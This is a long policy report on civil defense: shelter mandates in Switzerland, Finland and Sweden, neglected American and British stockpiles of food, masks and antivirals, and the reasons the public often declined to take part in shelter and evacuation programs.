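Switzerland began requiring shelters in new houses in its larger communities around 1950. In 1952 the government tried to extend the requirement to existing houses, and voters rejected the proposal by more than five to one. A federal law of 1963 applied the requirement to new buildings almost everywhere. An owner who doesn't build a shelter pays a fee for each missing place, and the municipality spends the money on public shelters. In peacetime, most Swiss shelters serve as cellars and storerooms, and local authorities must inspect them at least once every ten years.

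The broadcaster Swissinfo reported in 2009 that Switzerland had 8.6 million shelter places for about 7.5 million people, and that the shelters were worth 11.8 billion francs. That is roughly 1,400 francs per place, or $1,300 at the time. In 2006, private owners paid about three-quarters of that year's costs and the federal government about 6%. If a life is worth $10 million, a $1,300 place is worth its cost, ignoring upkeep, if it has at least a 1-in-7,700 chance of saving someone over the building's lifetime.

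Finland made shelters compulsory under apartment and office blocks in the 1950s, according to Reuters' *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them*. The Rescue Act, as translated on Finlex, the state's legal database, requires the owner of a new residential building or workplace with at least 1,200 square meters of floor space to build a shelter for the people who will use the building. The threshold is 1,500 square meters for factories, warehouses and places of assembly. Officials can grant an exemption if the shelter would cost far more than normal in relation to the building. Many shelters serve as sports halls, swimming pools or storage, but owners must be able to make them ready within 72 hours.

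Finland has 4.8 million shelter places for 5.5 million people, enough for 87% of the population. Most of the rest live in smaller buildings, and the City of Kerava's *Self preparedness* tells them to take cover at home. An Interior Ministry release reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2023) values the system at "billions of euros". If that means at least 2 billion, the average is at least 400 euros per place.

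The ministry examined the records of 245 shelter inspections and found that 91% of the shelters would give adequate protection against conventional weapons and 83% against gas and radiation. Most of the defects came from neglect or ignorance. The person responsible for a shelter was often an outside property manager who looked after several buildings. Some faults, such as a broken sewer valve, would take longer than 72 hours to repair.

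These results are good, but they probably make the shelters look better than they are. Owners must have the equipment inspected and maintained at least every ten years, according to *Civil defence shelters must be up to par during crisis* (2022) from SFS, the national standards body, but a shelter whose owner ignores this rule has no inspection record to examine. In 1986, under a stricter test, inspectors found at least one deficiency in two-thirds of the shelters in private buildings. The state also did not know how many shelters there were. SFS gave a figure of about 54,000 in 2022, but the ministry counted 50,500 the next year. In 2018, a member of the Finnish Parliament had complained that the authorities lacked exact information on working shelters and had neglected to monitor them.

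Sweden had a similar duty to build, but in the program's later decades the state reimbursed owners for the additional cost. The government stopped paying after the Cold War, and construction ended in 2002. Owners still have to maintain the shelters, many of which serve as storage or bicycle rooms. The country has about 64,000 shelters with room for seven million people, according to *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, a page from MCF, the national civil defense agency. Seven million is about two-thirds of the present population.

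Sweden resumed civil defense planning in 2015, a year after Russia seized Crimea, but shelters got little attention until the full invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 the government announced 800 million kronor in additional civil defense spending. The Local's *EXPLAINED* (2022) reported that the agency wanted to use part of it to renovate the largest city shelters and was sending a checklist to everyone who owned a building with a shelter. Its director-general thought that most shelters needed only simple maintenance, such as oiling hinges and treating rust. The whole 800 million would have come to about 114 kronor (roughly $12) per shelter place, which could pay for repairs but not for much new construction. Later that year, a government inquiry proposed stronger protection for civilians. Stockholms stad's *Ett stärkt skydd för civilbefolkningen vid höjd beredskap* (2023) records that the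 capital was still settling its reply in May 2023.

| | Rule | Who pays | Places | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2009 | New buildings include a shelter, or the owner pays a fee | Mostly owners | 8.6 million | about 115% |
| Finland, 2023 | Large new buildings include a shelter | Owners | 4.8 million | 87% |
| Sweden | Duty to build ended in 2002 | State reimbursed construction; owners maintain | 7 million | about 66% |
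| United States, 1963 | No duty to build | Federal government, for survey and stocks | 70 million usable | 37% |

A high share does not guarantee protection for as long as people might need it. Swedish shelters are meant to support their occupants for at least three days, but they don't provide food. In the earlier fallout example, with 1,000 roentgens an hour one hour after the explosion, someone who left after three days and stayed outdoors would receive about 560 roentgens by the end of the second week, which would probably be fatal. Moving to a basement instead would reduce the dose to about 56 roentgens.

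Shelters can also be in the wrong place. In the late 1980s, Helsinki had shelter space for everyone who slept in the city but for only 67% of the people there during the day. Pelastusopisto, Finland's rescue college, has recommended always sizing shelters in schools and care institutions by the number of people, since floor space is a poor guide to how many will need protection.

### Why some kept building

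The way countries paid for shelters probably explains much of why some kept building. An American shelter program needed Congress to approve its funding every year. If each vote had a 90% chance of success and the votes were independent, a program would survive 20 in a row only about 12% of the time. A rule that requires shelters in new buildings stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it. Its cost is also less visible, because it is a small part of the price of a new building and most taxpayers never get a bill for it.

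Sweden is a useful comparison because it resembles Finland in many ways but paid for shelters from the state budget, and it stopped building them. Norway weakens the case that funding explains the difference, because builders there paid for shelters themselves and the government still ended the duty in 1998. The Finnish and Swiss rules were also challenged. According to the Finnish Parliament's *Svar på skriftligt spörsmål om regeringens åtgärder för att avveckla normer* (2019), a member asked what the government would do to end the requirement and make construction cheaper. In Switzerland, the lower house voted for abolition in March 2011, days before the Fukushima nuclear accident. Parliament then kept the duty, but only for larger residential buildings.

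Finland also spent more public money on civil defense than the United States did, about $12 per person a year in the 1980s compared with about 70 cents. The Finnish program therefore did not rely only on making builders pay.

Neutrality, a popular explanation, strengthened the case for starting to build shelters, but it can't account for which countries continued. All three countries stayed outside the Cold War alliances. They had no nuclear weapons and no formal promise of protection from a country that had them. A neutral country could also hope to suffer only fallout from its neighbors' war, without direct attacks on its own cities. Shelters work best in that situation. But Ireland was neutral and built almost none, while Norway, a founding member of NATO, built places for nearly half its people. Finland has kept its shelter rule since joining NATO in 2023.

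High trust in government doesn't explain why Finland kept building shelters and Sweden stopped, because both countries have it. In 1952, Swiss voters were willing to protect future buildings but not to pay for work on their own. Trust may matter more for whether people follow instructions in an emergency.

Finland's geography and housing help explain why it kept building shelters. It has a long border with Russia and fought off a Soviet invasion, so the threat never seemed to vanish the way it did in Sweden. Its rule requiring shelters in buildings over 1,200 square meters also suits a country where many people live in apartment blocks. The same rule would have missed most families in the United States, who lived in detached houses. Bedrock matters less than its reputation suggests. Most Finnish shelters are reinforced rooms under ordinary buildings, although the City of Helsinki's *Civil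 defence* also describes large ones cut into rock.

With so few countries to compare, nobody can separate these causes cleanly. Most likely, fear of a neighbor or of fallout started the programs, and a standing duty on builders kept the Swiss and Finnish ones going through years when few people were afraid.

A building rule works slowly, which is a serious weakness. If new construction replaces 1.5% of a country's buildings each year, the rule reaches 14% of them in ten years and 60% in sixty. It therefore suits a concrete room, which stays useful for decades, much better than a defense that will soon be obsolete, as many defenses against AI will be. A government could still avoid the yearly vote by putting a permanent duty on companies, for example to screen orders for DNA, but it would have to revise the technical requirements far more often than Finland revises its rules for concrete.

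### The revival since 2022

Several European governments have returned to requiring shelters in new buildings. Estonia's parliament voted in 2025 to require them in large new buildings from July 2026. For housing, the threshold is 1,200 square meters, the same as in Finland. In January 2025, Norway's government proposed restoring the requirement it had ended in 1998, for new buildings over 1,000 square meters. Both measures add shelters only as new buildings go up, and most people will live in existing buildings for decades.

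Poland has tried to solve the problem of yearly budgets more directly. A law in force since January 2025 requires the government to spend at least 0.3% of national income on civil protection every year, and the large sums described at the beginning of this report come from that requirement. A later parliament could change the law, but it would have to do so openly. Finland has concentrated on exercises. In September 2026, more than 2,000 people in the city of Kuopio practiced protecting civilians during cyberattacks on power and water and under the threat of missiles.

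In the United States, Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act in 1994 and moved its remaining powers into disaster relief law. In June 2026 the White House published a National Resilience Strategy, intended to stop any adversary or hazard from holding the country's core interests at risk. Two months later, Thomas, Shelton and colleagues (2026) at CNA, an American research organization, called for a renewed civil defense program in *Civil Defense in the 21st Century*. They found that federal planning covers storms, terrorism, pandemics and cyber incidents but has no separate scenario for a military attack by another state. Civil defense also has no lasting, dedicated funding at any level of government.

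The CNA proposals include a national plan with roles for the armed forces, civilian agencies, companies and citizens, and 14 days of supplies in every home instead of the usually recommended 72 hours. Thomas and colleagues admire Finland's shelter network but don't recommend requiring shelters in American buildings. That is reasonable because they are most concerned about long failures of power, water, communications and supply chains.

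Their funding plan looks weaker. They would redirect federal grants created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and much of that money now goes to counterterrorism policing. Police departments that receive the grants would have reason to object, and the funding would still depend on Congress's yearly budget.

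## Stockpiles after the fear has passed

A concrete shelter lasts for decades with little care, but food, medicines and masks do not. Suppose a government buys $100 million worth of masks that last five years. Keeping that reserve fresh costs an average of $20 million a year for as long as the reserve exists. If the government buys all the masks at once, as often happens after a scare, they all expire together five years later, and replacing them costs the full $100 million at a time when officials have newer worries. If officials don't replace them, nobody suffers at first. The old boxes are still in the warehouse, so the loss may go unnoticed until somebody needs the masks.

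### The food in American fallout shelters

In 1962, as the federal government began stocking public shelters, *Foods for Fallout Shelters. II. Food Storage, Packaging, and Surveillance* warned that somebody would have to inspect the food regularly and replace it before it became unacceptable. The government bought about 165,000 tons of food and other supplies for $122 million. One of the main rations was a biscuit made of bulgur wheat. A defense official assured Congress that bulgur had stayed edible for 3,000 years in an Egyptian pyramid. By 1964, American companies had baked more than 20 billion of the biscuits, according to *At Cold War Nuclear Fallout Shelters, These Foods Were Stocked for Survival* (Pruitt, 2020).

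Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the program a few years later. GAO's *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971) reports that 103 million shelter spaces had supplies by mid-1970, about 53% of the spaces surveyors had identified. Many of the shelters held less than their full allotment. The civil defense office told the auditors that it had no supplies left to hand out and no money to buy more. It also said that much of the food and several of the medical items were already too old.

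The auditors returned in the mid-1970s. *Civil Defense* (Staats, 1977) reported that most of the food was rancid by then, though still edible. The supplies belonged to local communities, so the federal agency did not know how many shelters still had any. Eight Massachusetts communities had told the agency that their civil defense directors would inspect shelters that year, but five of the directors said they did not inspect them routinely, and two of the other three kept no records. Some water drums were full and others empty. A shelter at the former Boston Naval Shipyard was supposed to have supplies for more than 24,000 people, but the auditors found nothing there. The city's director said the Navy had removed the stocks without telling him.

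The same program also distributed about $46 million worth of radiation meters, which fared much better. The federal government paid the full cost of inspecting, repairing and calibrating them, and a defense agency that sampled them in 1974 and 1975 rated their condition excellent. Meters are easier to keep than biscuits, but they also had an owner with a maintenance budget, which the biscuits lacked.

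Communities donated some of the food overseas and forgot some of the rest. In 2006, workers inspecting the Brooklyn Bridge found water drums, medical supplies and more than 350,000 of the biscuits.

### Masks that nobody replaced

The Strategic National Stockpile, the American government's reserve of medicines and medical equipment, began in 1999 as a defense against chemical and biological attack. Officials used money that Congress provided in 2006 to add 104 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles) and 52 million surgical masks, according to *Recommendations for the National Strategic Pandemic Stockpile* (Holdren, Cassel and colleagues, 2020). Officials sent out most of the respirators during the swine flu pandemic of 2009. ProPublica puts the number at more than 85 million, while the figures in CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes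 political issue in election year* add up to about 98 million.

In early 2020 the stockpile had 12 million usable respirators and 5 million expired ones, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Those 17 million are close to what would have remained if officials had sent out 85 million and bought almost none afterwards.

Several decisions led to this. In 2011 the Obama administration asked for $655 million for the stockpile, partly to replenish it. Republicans had just won the House and wanted to cut spending, and Congress granted $534 million, 10% less than the year before. The administration itself then proposed only $486 million for the following year. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, told Congress that replacing expiring drugs, such as smallpox vaccines and anthrax treatments, would come first. According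 to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), the government committed about $4.8 billion to supplies for the stockpile from 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of it was for anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1%, was for protective equipment.

Officials did this because hospitals buy masks all the time, while the anthrax vaccine has hardly any customers except governments. The vaccine expires after four years, and without regular orders its manufacturer might stop making it. Still, replacing 85 million respirators at an assumed price of $1 each would have cost less than 2% of the $4.8 billion.

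Even a fully restored reserve of 104 million masks would have been only 3% of the 3.5 billion that officials estimated a severe pandemic would require. At $1 per mask and a shelf life of five years, keeping 3.5 billion fresh would cost $700 million a year, more than the stockpile's whole budget in most of those years. The country therefore depended on factories as well as warehouses. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) found that staff properly distributed what they had, but that many suppliers were abroad and the health system relied on just-in-time deliveries. By April 2020 the protective equipment was nearly gone (Biesecker, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*, 2020). By October, after emergency spending, the stockpile had eight times as many respirators as before the pandemic,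 according to *Building a More Resilient Strategic National Stockpile* (2020). If that means eight times the 12 million usable ones, it had about 96 million, slightly fewer than officials had bought with the 2006 money.

California let a larger program lapse to save much less than it had spent. In 2006, when experts feared a bird flu pandemic, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration spent more than $200 million on three 200-bed mobile hospitals, 50 million respirators, 2,400 ventilators and equipment for 21,000 additional beds. In 2011 the state had a deficit of about $26 billion, and Governor Jerry Brown ended the funding for upkeep. The Los Angeles Times and the news organization Reveal reported in March 2020 that this had saved at most $5.8 million a year, or about $52 million over nine years. The state still had 21 million respirators in 2020, but they had expired. That spring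 it agreed to pay $3.30 each for new ones, so replacing 50 million at that price would have cost $165 million. The mobile hospitals' 600 beds would have held under 3% of the roughly 22,000 COVID-19 patients in California's hospitals at the peak in January 2021.

Britain kept its pandemic reserve but let much of it age. The Guardian calculated from government accounts that the value of the stock fell from £831 million in 2013 to £506 million in 2019. When the World Health Organization declared an international emergency in January 2020, 20.9 million of the 26.3 million respirators were past their expiry dates, according to Channel 4 News. Officials had chosen to test old stock and extend its dates instead of replacing it all, so some of these masks were probably still usable. The reserve contained no gowns, because planners had designed it for influenza. The government's advisers on respiratory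 viruses had recommended adding gowns in June 2019, but officials had not bought any when the pandemic began.

The National Audit Office later calculated that Britain had spent £12.5 billion on protective equipment between February and July 2020, and that the same items would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. Buying in advance costs £2.5 billion for certain, while waiting costs £12.5 billion if a pandemic comes. Ignoring storage and any lives saved, buying early is cheaper on average if the chance of a pandemic during the equipment's shelf life is above 20%. With a five-year shelf life, that threshold is equivalent to a pandemic about every 23 years. Pandemics have been somewhat rarer than that, so price alone doesn't quite justify such a large reserve, but saving a small number of lives would make up the difference.

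### Antivirals

Governments bought and kept the influenza drug oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu. The main problem was disagreement over how much good it would do, rather than neglect. Britain spent £424 million on Tamiflu and £136 million on a similar drug, zanamivir, between 2006 and 2013. The National Audit Office found that the government had written off £74 million worth of Tamiflu because the health service had not kept adequate records of how it stored the drug during the 2009 pandemic. The United States spent about $1.3 billion on antivirals.

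Part of the case for buying oseltamivir was a 2003 analysis that pooled ten trials funded by its manufacturer, Roche, and found that the drug cut hospital admissions by more than half. Researchers had published only two of the ten trials in full. Reviewers for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, asked Roche for the complete trial reports and spent about four years getting them. Their 2014 review covered 46 trials of the two drugs, with more than 24,000 participants. In adults, oseltamivir shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and caused nausea and vomiting in roughly one patient in 25. The reviewers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications. Taking it before falling ill did make people less likely to develop symptoms.

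Defenders replied that the trials had mostly enrolled people who were not very sick, and so provided little evidence about deaths. Muthuri and colleagues, also in 2014, pooled records of more than 29,000 hospital patients from the 2009 pandemic. Compared with untreated patients, those who received such drugs had 19% lower odds of dying, and those who received them within two days of falling ill had about half the odds. But doctors had chosen whom to treat, and patients had to survive long enough to get the drug, which makes it look better than it is. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues reanalyzed the oseltamivir trials and found that 0.6% of treated patients were admitted to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those given a placebo. They counted only patients with confirmed influenza, while Cochrane counted everyone who had taken the drug, which is more relevant to a doctor who has no quick test. Roche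 helped fund both the Muthuri and Dobson studies. A larger review of outpatient trials in 2023, by Hanula and colleagues, found no clear reduction in admissions, as Cochrane had.

The disagreement over whether the drugs prevent deaths matters more than their price. Britain spent £560 million, about $900 million at the time. If a life is worth $10 million, the purchase breaks even at 90 lives saved in expectation. In a pandemic with 50,000 hospital deaths, a 19% reduction would save 9,500 people, so a 1-in-100 chance of such a pandemic would justify the purchase. If the drugs prevent no deaths, only the shorter illness could justify it. A large trial early in the next pandemic could settle the question within weeks, and governments could prepare one now for a small fraction of what they spent on the drugs.

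### Readiness on paper

In October 2019, two American research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their preparations for epidemics. The researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries with far lower scores. Several early studies found either no relationship between scores and outcomes or worse outcomes in countries with higher scores. Abbey and colleagues (2020), for example, found that the scores did not predict how well 36 wealthy countries performed.

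Comparisons across the whole world can mislead, because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and better death records. Two invented countries show how much this can matter:

| | Older, richer country | Younger, poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people infected | 20% | 60% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 10 | 3 |
| Actual deaths per million people | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 90% | 20% |
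| Recorded deaths per million people | 1,800 | 360 |

The richer country appears to have done five times worse, although it kept infections to a third of the other country's rate.

In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems by using estimates of all excess deaths and adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality, though the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Several of these researchers had worked on the Index, so their findings call for some caution. A 2022 study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet*, also adjusted for age but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or deaths per infection. It did find lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another.

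The Index probably measures useful things, such as laboratories and trained staff, but it can't show whether a government will use them. It gave the United States the top overall score but ranked it 175th for access to health care, a weakness that the overall score hid.

### What has kept reserves usable

The cheapest improvement is to test old stock before throwing it away. The Food and Drug Administration runs a program that tests drugs from American military reserves, and Lyon and colleagues reported on it in 2006. Of 3,005 batches of 122 products, 88% remained good for at least a year after their expiry dates, and the average extension was five and a half years. Shelf life varied between batches of the same drug, so the testing has to continue. The Strategic National Stockpile uses similar tests, though GAO notes that the products still have to be replaced eventually.

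Rotation avoids most of the waste, because the holder sells or uses the oldest goods and buys new ones. Switzerland requires importers and manufacturers to hold several months' supply of fuel, staple foods and important medicines, which they rotate through their normal trade. The government has repeatedly released antibiotics from these stocks during shortages, and it released fuel in 2018 when the Rhine was too low for fully loaded barges. The system covers only the goods that firms are required to stock. Switzerland had given up its ethanol reserve shortly before the pandemic, and it ran short of disinfectant in 2020.

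Rotation also limits the size of a fresh stockpile to yearly use multiplied by shelf life. If hospitals used 100 million respirators a year and each lasted five years, they could keep at most 500 million fresh, a seventh of the estimated need in a severe pandemic. For smallpox vaccine, which almost nobody uses in normal times, the limit is close to zero. FAS, an American policy organization, has proposed a rotating reserve of respirators, but the proposal doesn't yet show that one would work on that scale.

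If a supply can't be maintained by rotation, a government can pay for the ability to produce it quickly. In 2004 the American government began paying a vaccine manufacturer to keep a year-round supply of eggs, which removed the seasonal deadline that had hurried officials in 1976. But when a new influenza virus appeared in April 2009, vaccination did not begin until October, the month infections peaked. Borse and colleagues estimated that the vaccine prevented 200 to 500 deaths, in a pandemic that killed about 12,000 Americans. Newer methods of making vaccines are faster. The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* says they might reduce the need to store some vaccines, but that the stockpile can't rely on them until they are proven.

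Production capacity can decay too. In 2012 the government contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to have a factory in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. In 2021, workers there contaminated a batch of COVID-19 vaccine with material from another vaccine, and congressional investigators later reported that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine was wasted. Paying for regular, inspected production would have been a better guarantee of readiness than paying mainly for a building.

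Unannounced tests can reveal such faults early, including faults in distribution. In 2024 GAO found that during COVID-19 and mpox, states had been unsure how to request supplies from the national stockpile and whom to ask. A surprise request for a single truckload would have exposed that confusion. The best evidence for this kind of test comes from hospitals. In 2016, New York City's health department sent people posing as patients with possible measles or MERS, a dangerous coronavirus infection, into 49 emergency departments. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of the 95 visits but cleaned their own hands in only 36%. The exercise found faults that reviewing a written plan would have missed. It did not measure whether the hospitals then corrected them, which would take a second surprise visit.

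## Why much of the public did not take part

A few officials can maintain a stockpile, but home shelter programs and evacuation plans depend on millions of people acting. Planners tended to assume that they would. In estimating how many lives shelters could save, the Department of Defense (1963) assumed that only 10% of people would fail to use one. But about 60% of Londoners interviewed in November 1940, when bombs were falling most nights, were not using a shelter.

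People refused to take part in civil defense for at least four reasons. Some did not believe the measures would work. Some could not bear to think about the disaster, or did not want to survive it. Others thought the measures were morally wrong, or suspected that the government wanted to make war more acceptable. The difference matters to planners because better evidence can persuade people who doubt that a measure would work, but not those who object to it morally.

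### Compulsory drills in New York

From 1954 to 1961, the American government held a yearly exercise called Operation Alert, in which dozens of cities rehearsed a nuclear attack. From 1955, people in New York State who failed to take cover risked a $500 fine and a year in jail, according to Grems-Doolittle Library (2015). On June 15, 1955, police arrested a group of fewer than 30 pacifists who stayed outdoors in City Hall Park in Manhattan, including Dorothy Day, editor of the *Catholic Worker* newspaper, and the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin. Only one Supreme Court justice voted to hear their case, according to CONELRAD's *Operation Alert 1955 Protests* (2010).

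The protests stayed small until 1960, when a group of young mothers took over much of the organizing. According to PBS, they asked people to dress in their best clothes, bring their children and stand for a single belief, that peace was the only defense against nuclear war. About 1,000 people came, and the police arrested 26. Marquette University's *Civil Defense Drill Protests* puts the next year's crowd at almost 2,000, while PBS puts it at 2,500. The government then dropped the exercise. CONELRAD reports that the New York police had asked it to.

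In an early leaflet, which the Zinn Education Project reprints, the pacifists expressed distrust of the government's motive, calling the drill a military act meant "to prepare the collective mind for war". By 1960 the organizers were mainly arguing that taking cover was useless against a hydrogen bomb and gave people a false sense of security, as The Village Voice's *Norman Mailer Wouldn't Duck and Cover* reported at the time. Far more people were willing to risk arrest, or at least to turn up, for that argument. The argument was probably right about Manhattan, but not about towns that would have received only fallout.

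### The shelter craze of 1961

On July 25, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy told a television audience of 50 million that he would soon let every citizen know how to protect their family. The country then had only about 1,500 home shelters, according to American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom'd*. Officials distributed 22 million copies of a booklet on building a shelter. Swimming pool contractors and car dealers went into the shelter business.

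Very few people bought shelters. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, officials handed out 260,000 booklets, but only 19 people had applied for a building permit by mid-November. A year after the speech, only 3,500 people in the whole country had asked for a federally insured shelter loan. Bishop's *The Struggle to Sell Survival* describes a Michigan lumber dealer, James Cline, who put a $725 steel shelter on display. More than 2,000 people walked through it in eight weeks, but Cline sold only one.

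Polls of intention were more encouraging. *The Fallout Protection Booklet* (Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues, 1963) reports on telephone interviews with 3,514 adults in eight cities in December 1961, in which 52% agreed that parents had a duty to protect their children by building a shelter. A Gallup poll from the period, reported in *Time*, found that 12 million families had done something to prepare for an attack, and that 9 million of them had stored food. Even families with firm plans often did not build a shelter. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) describes interviews with 79 families in the Northeast who had taken out a permit or otherwise planned a shelter, of whom only 43 said they had built one.

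Nobody knows how many shelters Americans built, partly because owners hid them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) cites an estimate of 200,000 by 1965, or one household in 266. But *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs* (Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues, 1964) reports that 2.2% of the 1,434 people in a national survey in mid-1963 said they had one, which would be one household in 45. The sampling error of about 0.8 points either way is far too small to explain the gap. Most likely, many people counted a basement corner that they had reinforced or merely chosen. Levine and Modell found that few of the shelters people reported met government specifications.

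Some people had practical reasons for not building shelters. In Elk Grove Village, Illinois, the crawl spaces were too low for a shelter and the water table was too high to dig one. The manufacturer of Cline's shelter promised that two men could assemble it in two to four hours, but another dealer's crew took ten hours and then had ten more hours of work to fill the walls with sand. One official inspected 30 home shelters and found that 27 failed the minimum requirements. In the eight cities, 67% of people thought shelters cost more than most families could afford. Three-quarters would have accepted one that the government built for free, according to Gizmodo.

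### Could an owner shut out the neighbors?

A hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters in August 1961 that he had put four rifles in his shelter to keep neighbors out, and tear gas in case they got in before he did. A civil defense official in Riverside County, California, advised residents to pack pistols against refugees from Los Angeles.

L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest who had taught ethics, defended such owners in the magazine *America* that September. He argued that the right of self-defense covers the goods a person needs to stay alive, including a shelter during an attack. He said that giving up your place to a neighbor would be heroic, but that Christianity does not require it.

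Most clergy who spoke up were appalled. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called it utterly immoral to drive neighbors away with a gun, and added that the people most needed after an attack were the least likely to dig a private hole. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr accused McHugh of justifying murder. Dun's point is partly about policy. A government that tells each family to save itself creates the conflict between shelter owners and their neighbors, whatever the owners then do. A public shelter with room for the whole street would have avoided most of that conflict.

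Both sides assumed that letting people in would doom the family, which was not always true. If five people with two weeks of food admitted three neighbors, the food would last almost nine days. If they all then moved to an ordinary basement, each would receive only about 15 more roentgens by the end of the second week in the earlier fallout example. Heat and stale air in a small room would have been a stricter limit than food.

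American Heritage credits the clergy with turning the country against home shelters. People building shelters began to ask contractors for secrecy, and one Milwaukee firm advertised unmarked trucks. Federal approvals of shelter loans fell from 1,224 in October to 894 in November, by Bishop's figures. But the Berlin crisis was easing in the same weeks, and scientists had begun to criticize the shelters on technical grounds.

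### How common each reason was

The survey by Berlo and colleagues allows a rough comparison. They conducted it during the quarrel, but only in eight cities, which can't represent the whole country.

| Reason | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | I could do nothing now to protect myself from fallout if bombs fell on or near my community | 64% |
| Disbelief | Even far from the blast, a shelter gives little or no chance of escaping radiation sickness | 22% |
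| Not wanting to face it | I wouldn't want to live through an attack if most of my friends and neighbors were dead | 30% |
| Not wanting to face it | Life afterwards would be too savage to be worth living | 27% |
| Moral objection | Building a shelter is wrong in the eyes of God | 7% |

By far the most common reason people did not take part was that they doubted shelters would save them, mostly because of where they lived. Seventy percent expected bombs to fall on their own community, while three-quarters thought shelters gave people beyond the blast at least some chance of surviving.

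Avoidance is harder to measure, since people who avoid a subject may not tell an interviewer so. Levine and Modell found that parents worried more about war than other people but favored shelters less, and suggested that the thought of annihilation most distressed those with a family to lose. Cline's neighbors were "confused, frightened, angry" and accused Cline of warmongering. But people in the nine communities that Levine and Modell studied favored shelters more after answering a series of questions about nuclear war, so thinking about the disaster evidently didn't put most of them off.

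Few people objected morally to building a shelter, though those who did were loud. Respondents were asked about building a shelter, not about shooting a neighbor, and 59% expected that an owner would have to fight people off. Some of them may have decided against a shelter for that reason without condemning anyone who built one.

Berlo and colleagues did not ask about the government's motives. In the American National Election Studies, about three-quarters of Americans in 1958 and 1964 trusted the government to do what was right most of the time, so distrust can hardly explain why almost nobody built a shelter. Heibel (2023), in *Unintended Protection Factor*, argues that official advice about fallout made people more skeptical of nuclear policy by teaching them what nuclear weapons tests were doing. That may well be true of the people who protested, but most buyers were instead suspicious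 of the salesmen, some of whom posed as civil defense officials.

### Was the public more willing than its leaders?

Civil defense officials had a different explanation. They believed that ordinary people wanted protection and that Congress, the press and intellectuals stood in the way. Their polls gave them plenty of support. Mast (1967), in *Orientations Toward Community and Private Shelter Systems*, cites national surveys in which 74% favored a law requiring every community to build public shelters in 1960, and 84% favored public shelters in 1966. (The questions differed, so the rise may not be real.)

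Nehnevajsa and colleagues asked in 1963 how much the country should spend per person on civil defense. The median answer was $20.32 a year, or $3.8 billion in total, when the Kennedy administration was asking for about $300 million. This median is inflated because almost a quarter of those with an opinion said "any amount necessary" and were ranked above everyone who named a sum. Without them, it falls to about $9.65, or $1.8 billion in total, which is still six times what the administration wanted.

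The minority who opposed public shelters were also unusually visible, because they included a disproportionate share of the people who sign open letters and write for magazines. In the 1966 survey, 35% of opponents had been to college, compared with 18% of those who strongly favored the shelters.

But respondents could approve without doing or paying anything. When Levine and Modell's interviewers asked 1,382 people in early 1963 to name the most important problems facing their town or the country, three mentioned shelters. Only 10% had talked about the subject recently, and people wanted hospitals and schools first. When asked about public shelters in their own community, 57% supported them, and about 75% did if the state or federal government paid. According to Mast, even the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led no more than 14% of Americans to start building a shelter or think about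 it.

The officials were therefore right that voters would have accepted a much larger public program, and any leaders who expected a revolt misread them. But the officials mistook acceptance for demand. A member of Congress could cut the shelter budget without losing votes, because hardly anyone who favored shelters cared enough to notice. The Office of Civil Defense paid for all three studies, although it often found the results unwelcome.

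### Refusals in the 1980s

Crisis relocation needed local governments to help evacuate the cities, and more than a hundred towns, cities and counties refused to plan for it. The council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, instead sent residents a booklet explaining that they had nowhere to hide. Elected officials were refusing on the public's behalf, which fits the civil defense planners' complaint, but they had good practical reasons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one plan still in force in 1990 would have sent 45,400 people from Fairfax County, Virginia, on a five-hour drive to Greenbrier County, West Virginia. The evacuees would have more than doubled Greenbrier County's population, and nobody had set aside food or shelter for them.

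In 1982 T. K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense who had earlier worked on Boeing's casualty study, told an interviewer, "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it." His plan was for people to dig a hole, cover it with doors and pile three feet of earth on top. Jones was right about the physics of fallout, since three feet of earth blocks about 99.9% of the gamma radiation. But the claim that everybody would survive was absurd, and the remark persuaded many people that the government did not take nuclear war seriously.

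Doctors became the program's most effective critics. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group founded in the early 1960s and revived around 1980, held public meetings at which doctors described what one bomb would do to the city where they were speaking. Its international counterpart, founded by American and Soviet doctors, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. The doctors argued mainly that a nuclear attack would injure far more people than hospitals could treat. The Office of Technology Assessment had estimated that the United States could treat 1,000 to 2,000 severe burn cases, while a single weapon might cause more than 10,000. In 1983 the British Medical Association likewise concluded that Britain's health service could not cope with the casualties of a single one-megaton bomb.

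The doctors were right that hospitals could not have treated all the casualties of a nuclear war. But that shortage was a reason to prevent injuries, and shelter could prevent some of them, because someone who avoided a radiation dose in a basement would not need a hospital bed. The doctors replied that only preventing the war could prevent most of the injuries, which was true for people near the explosions but not for everyone downwind.

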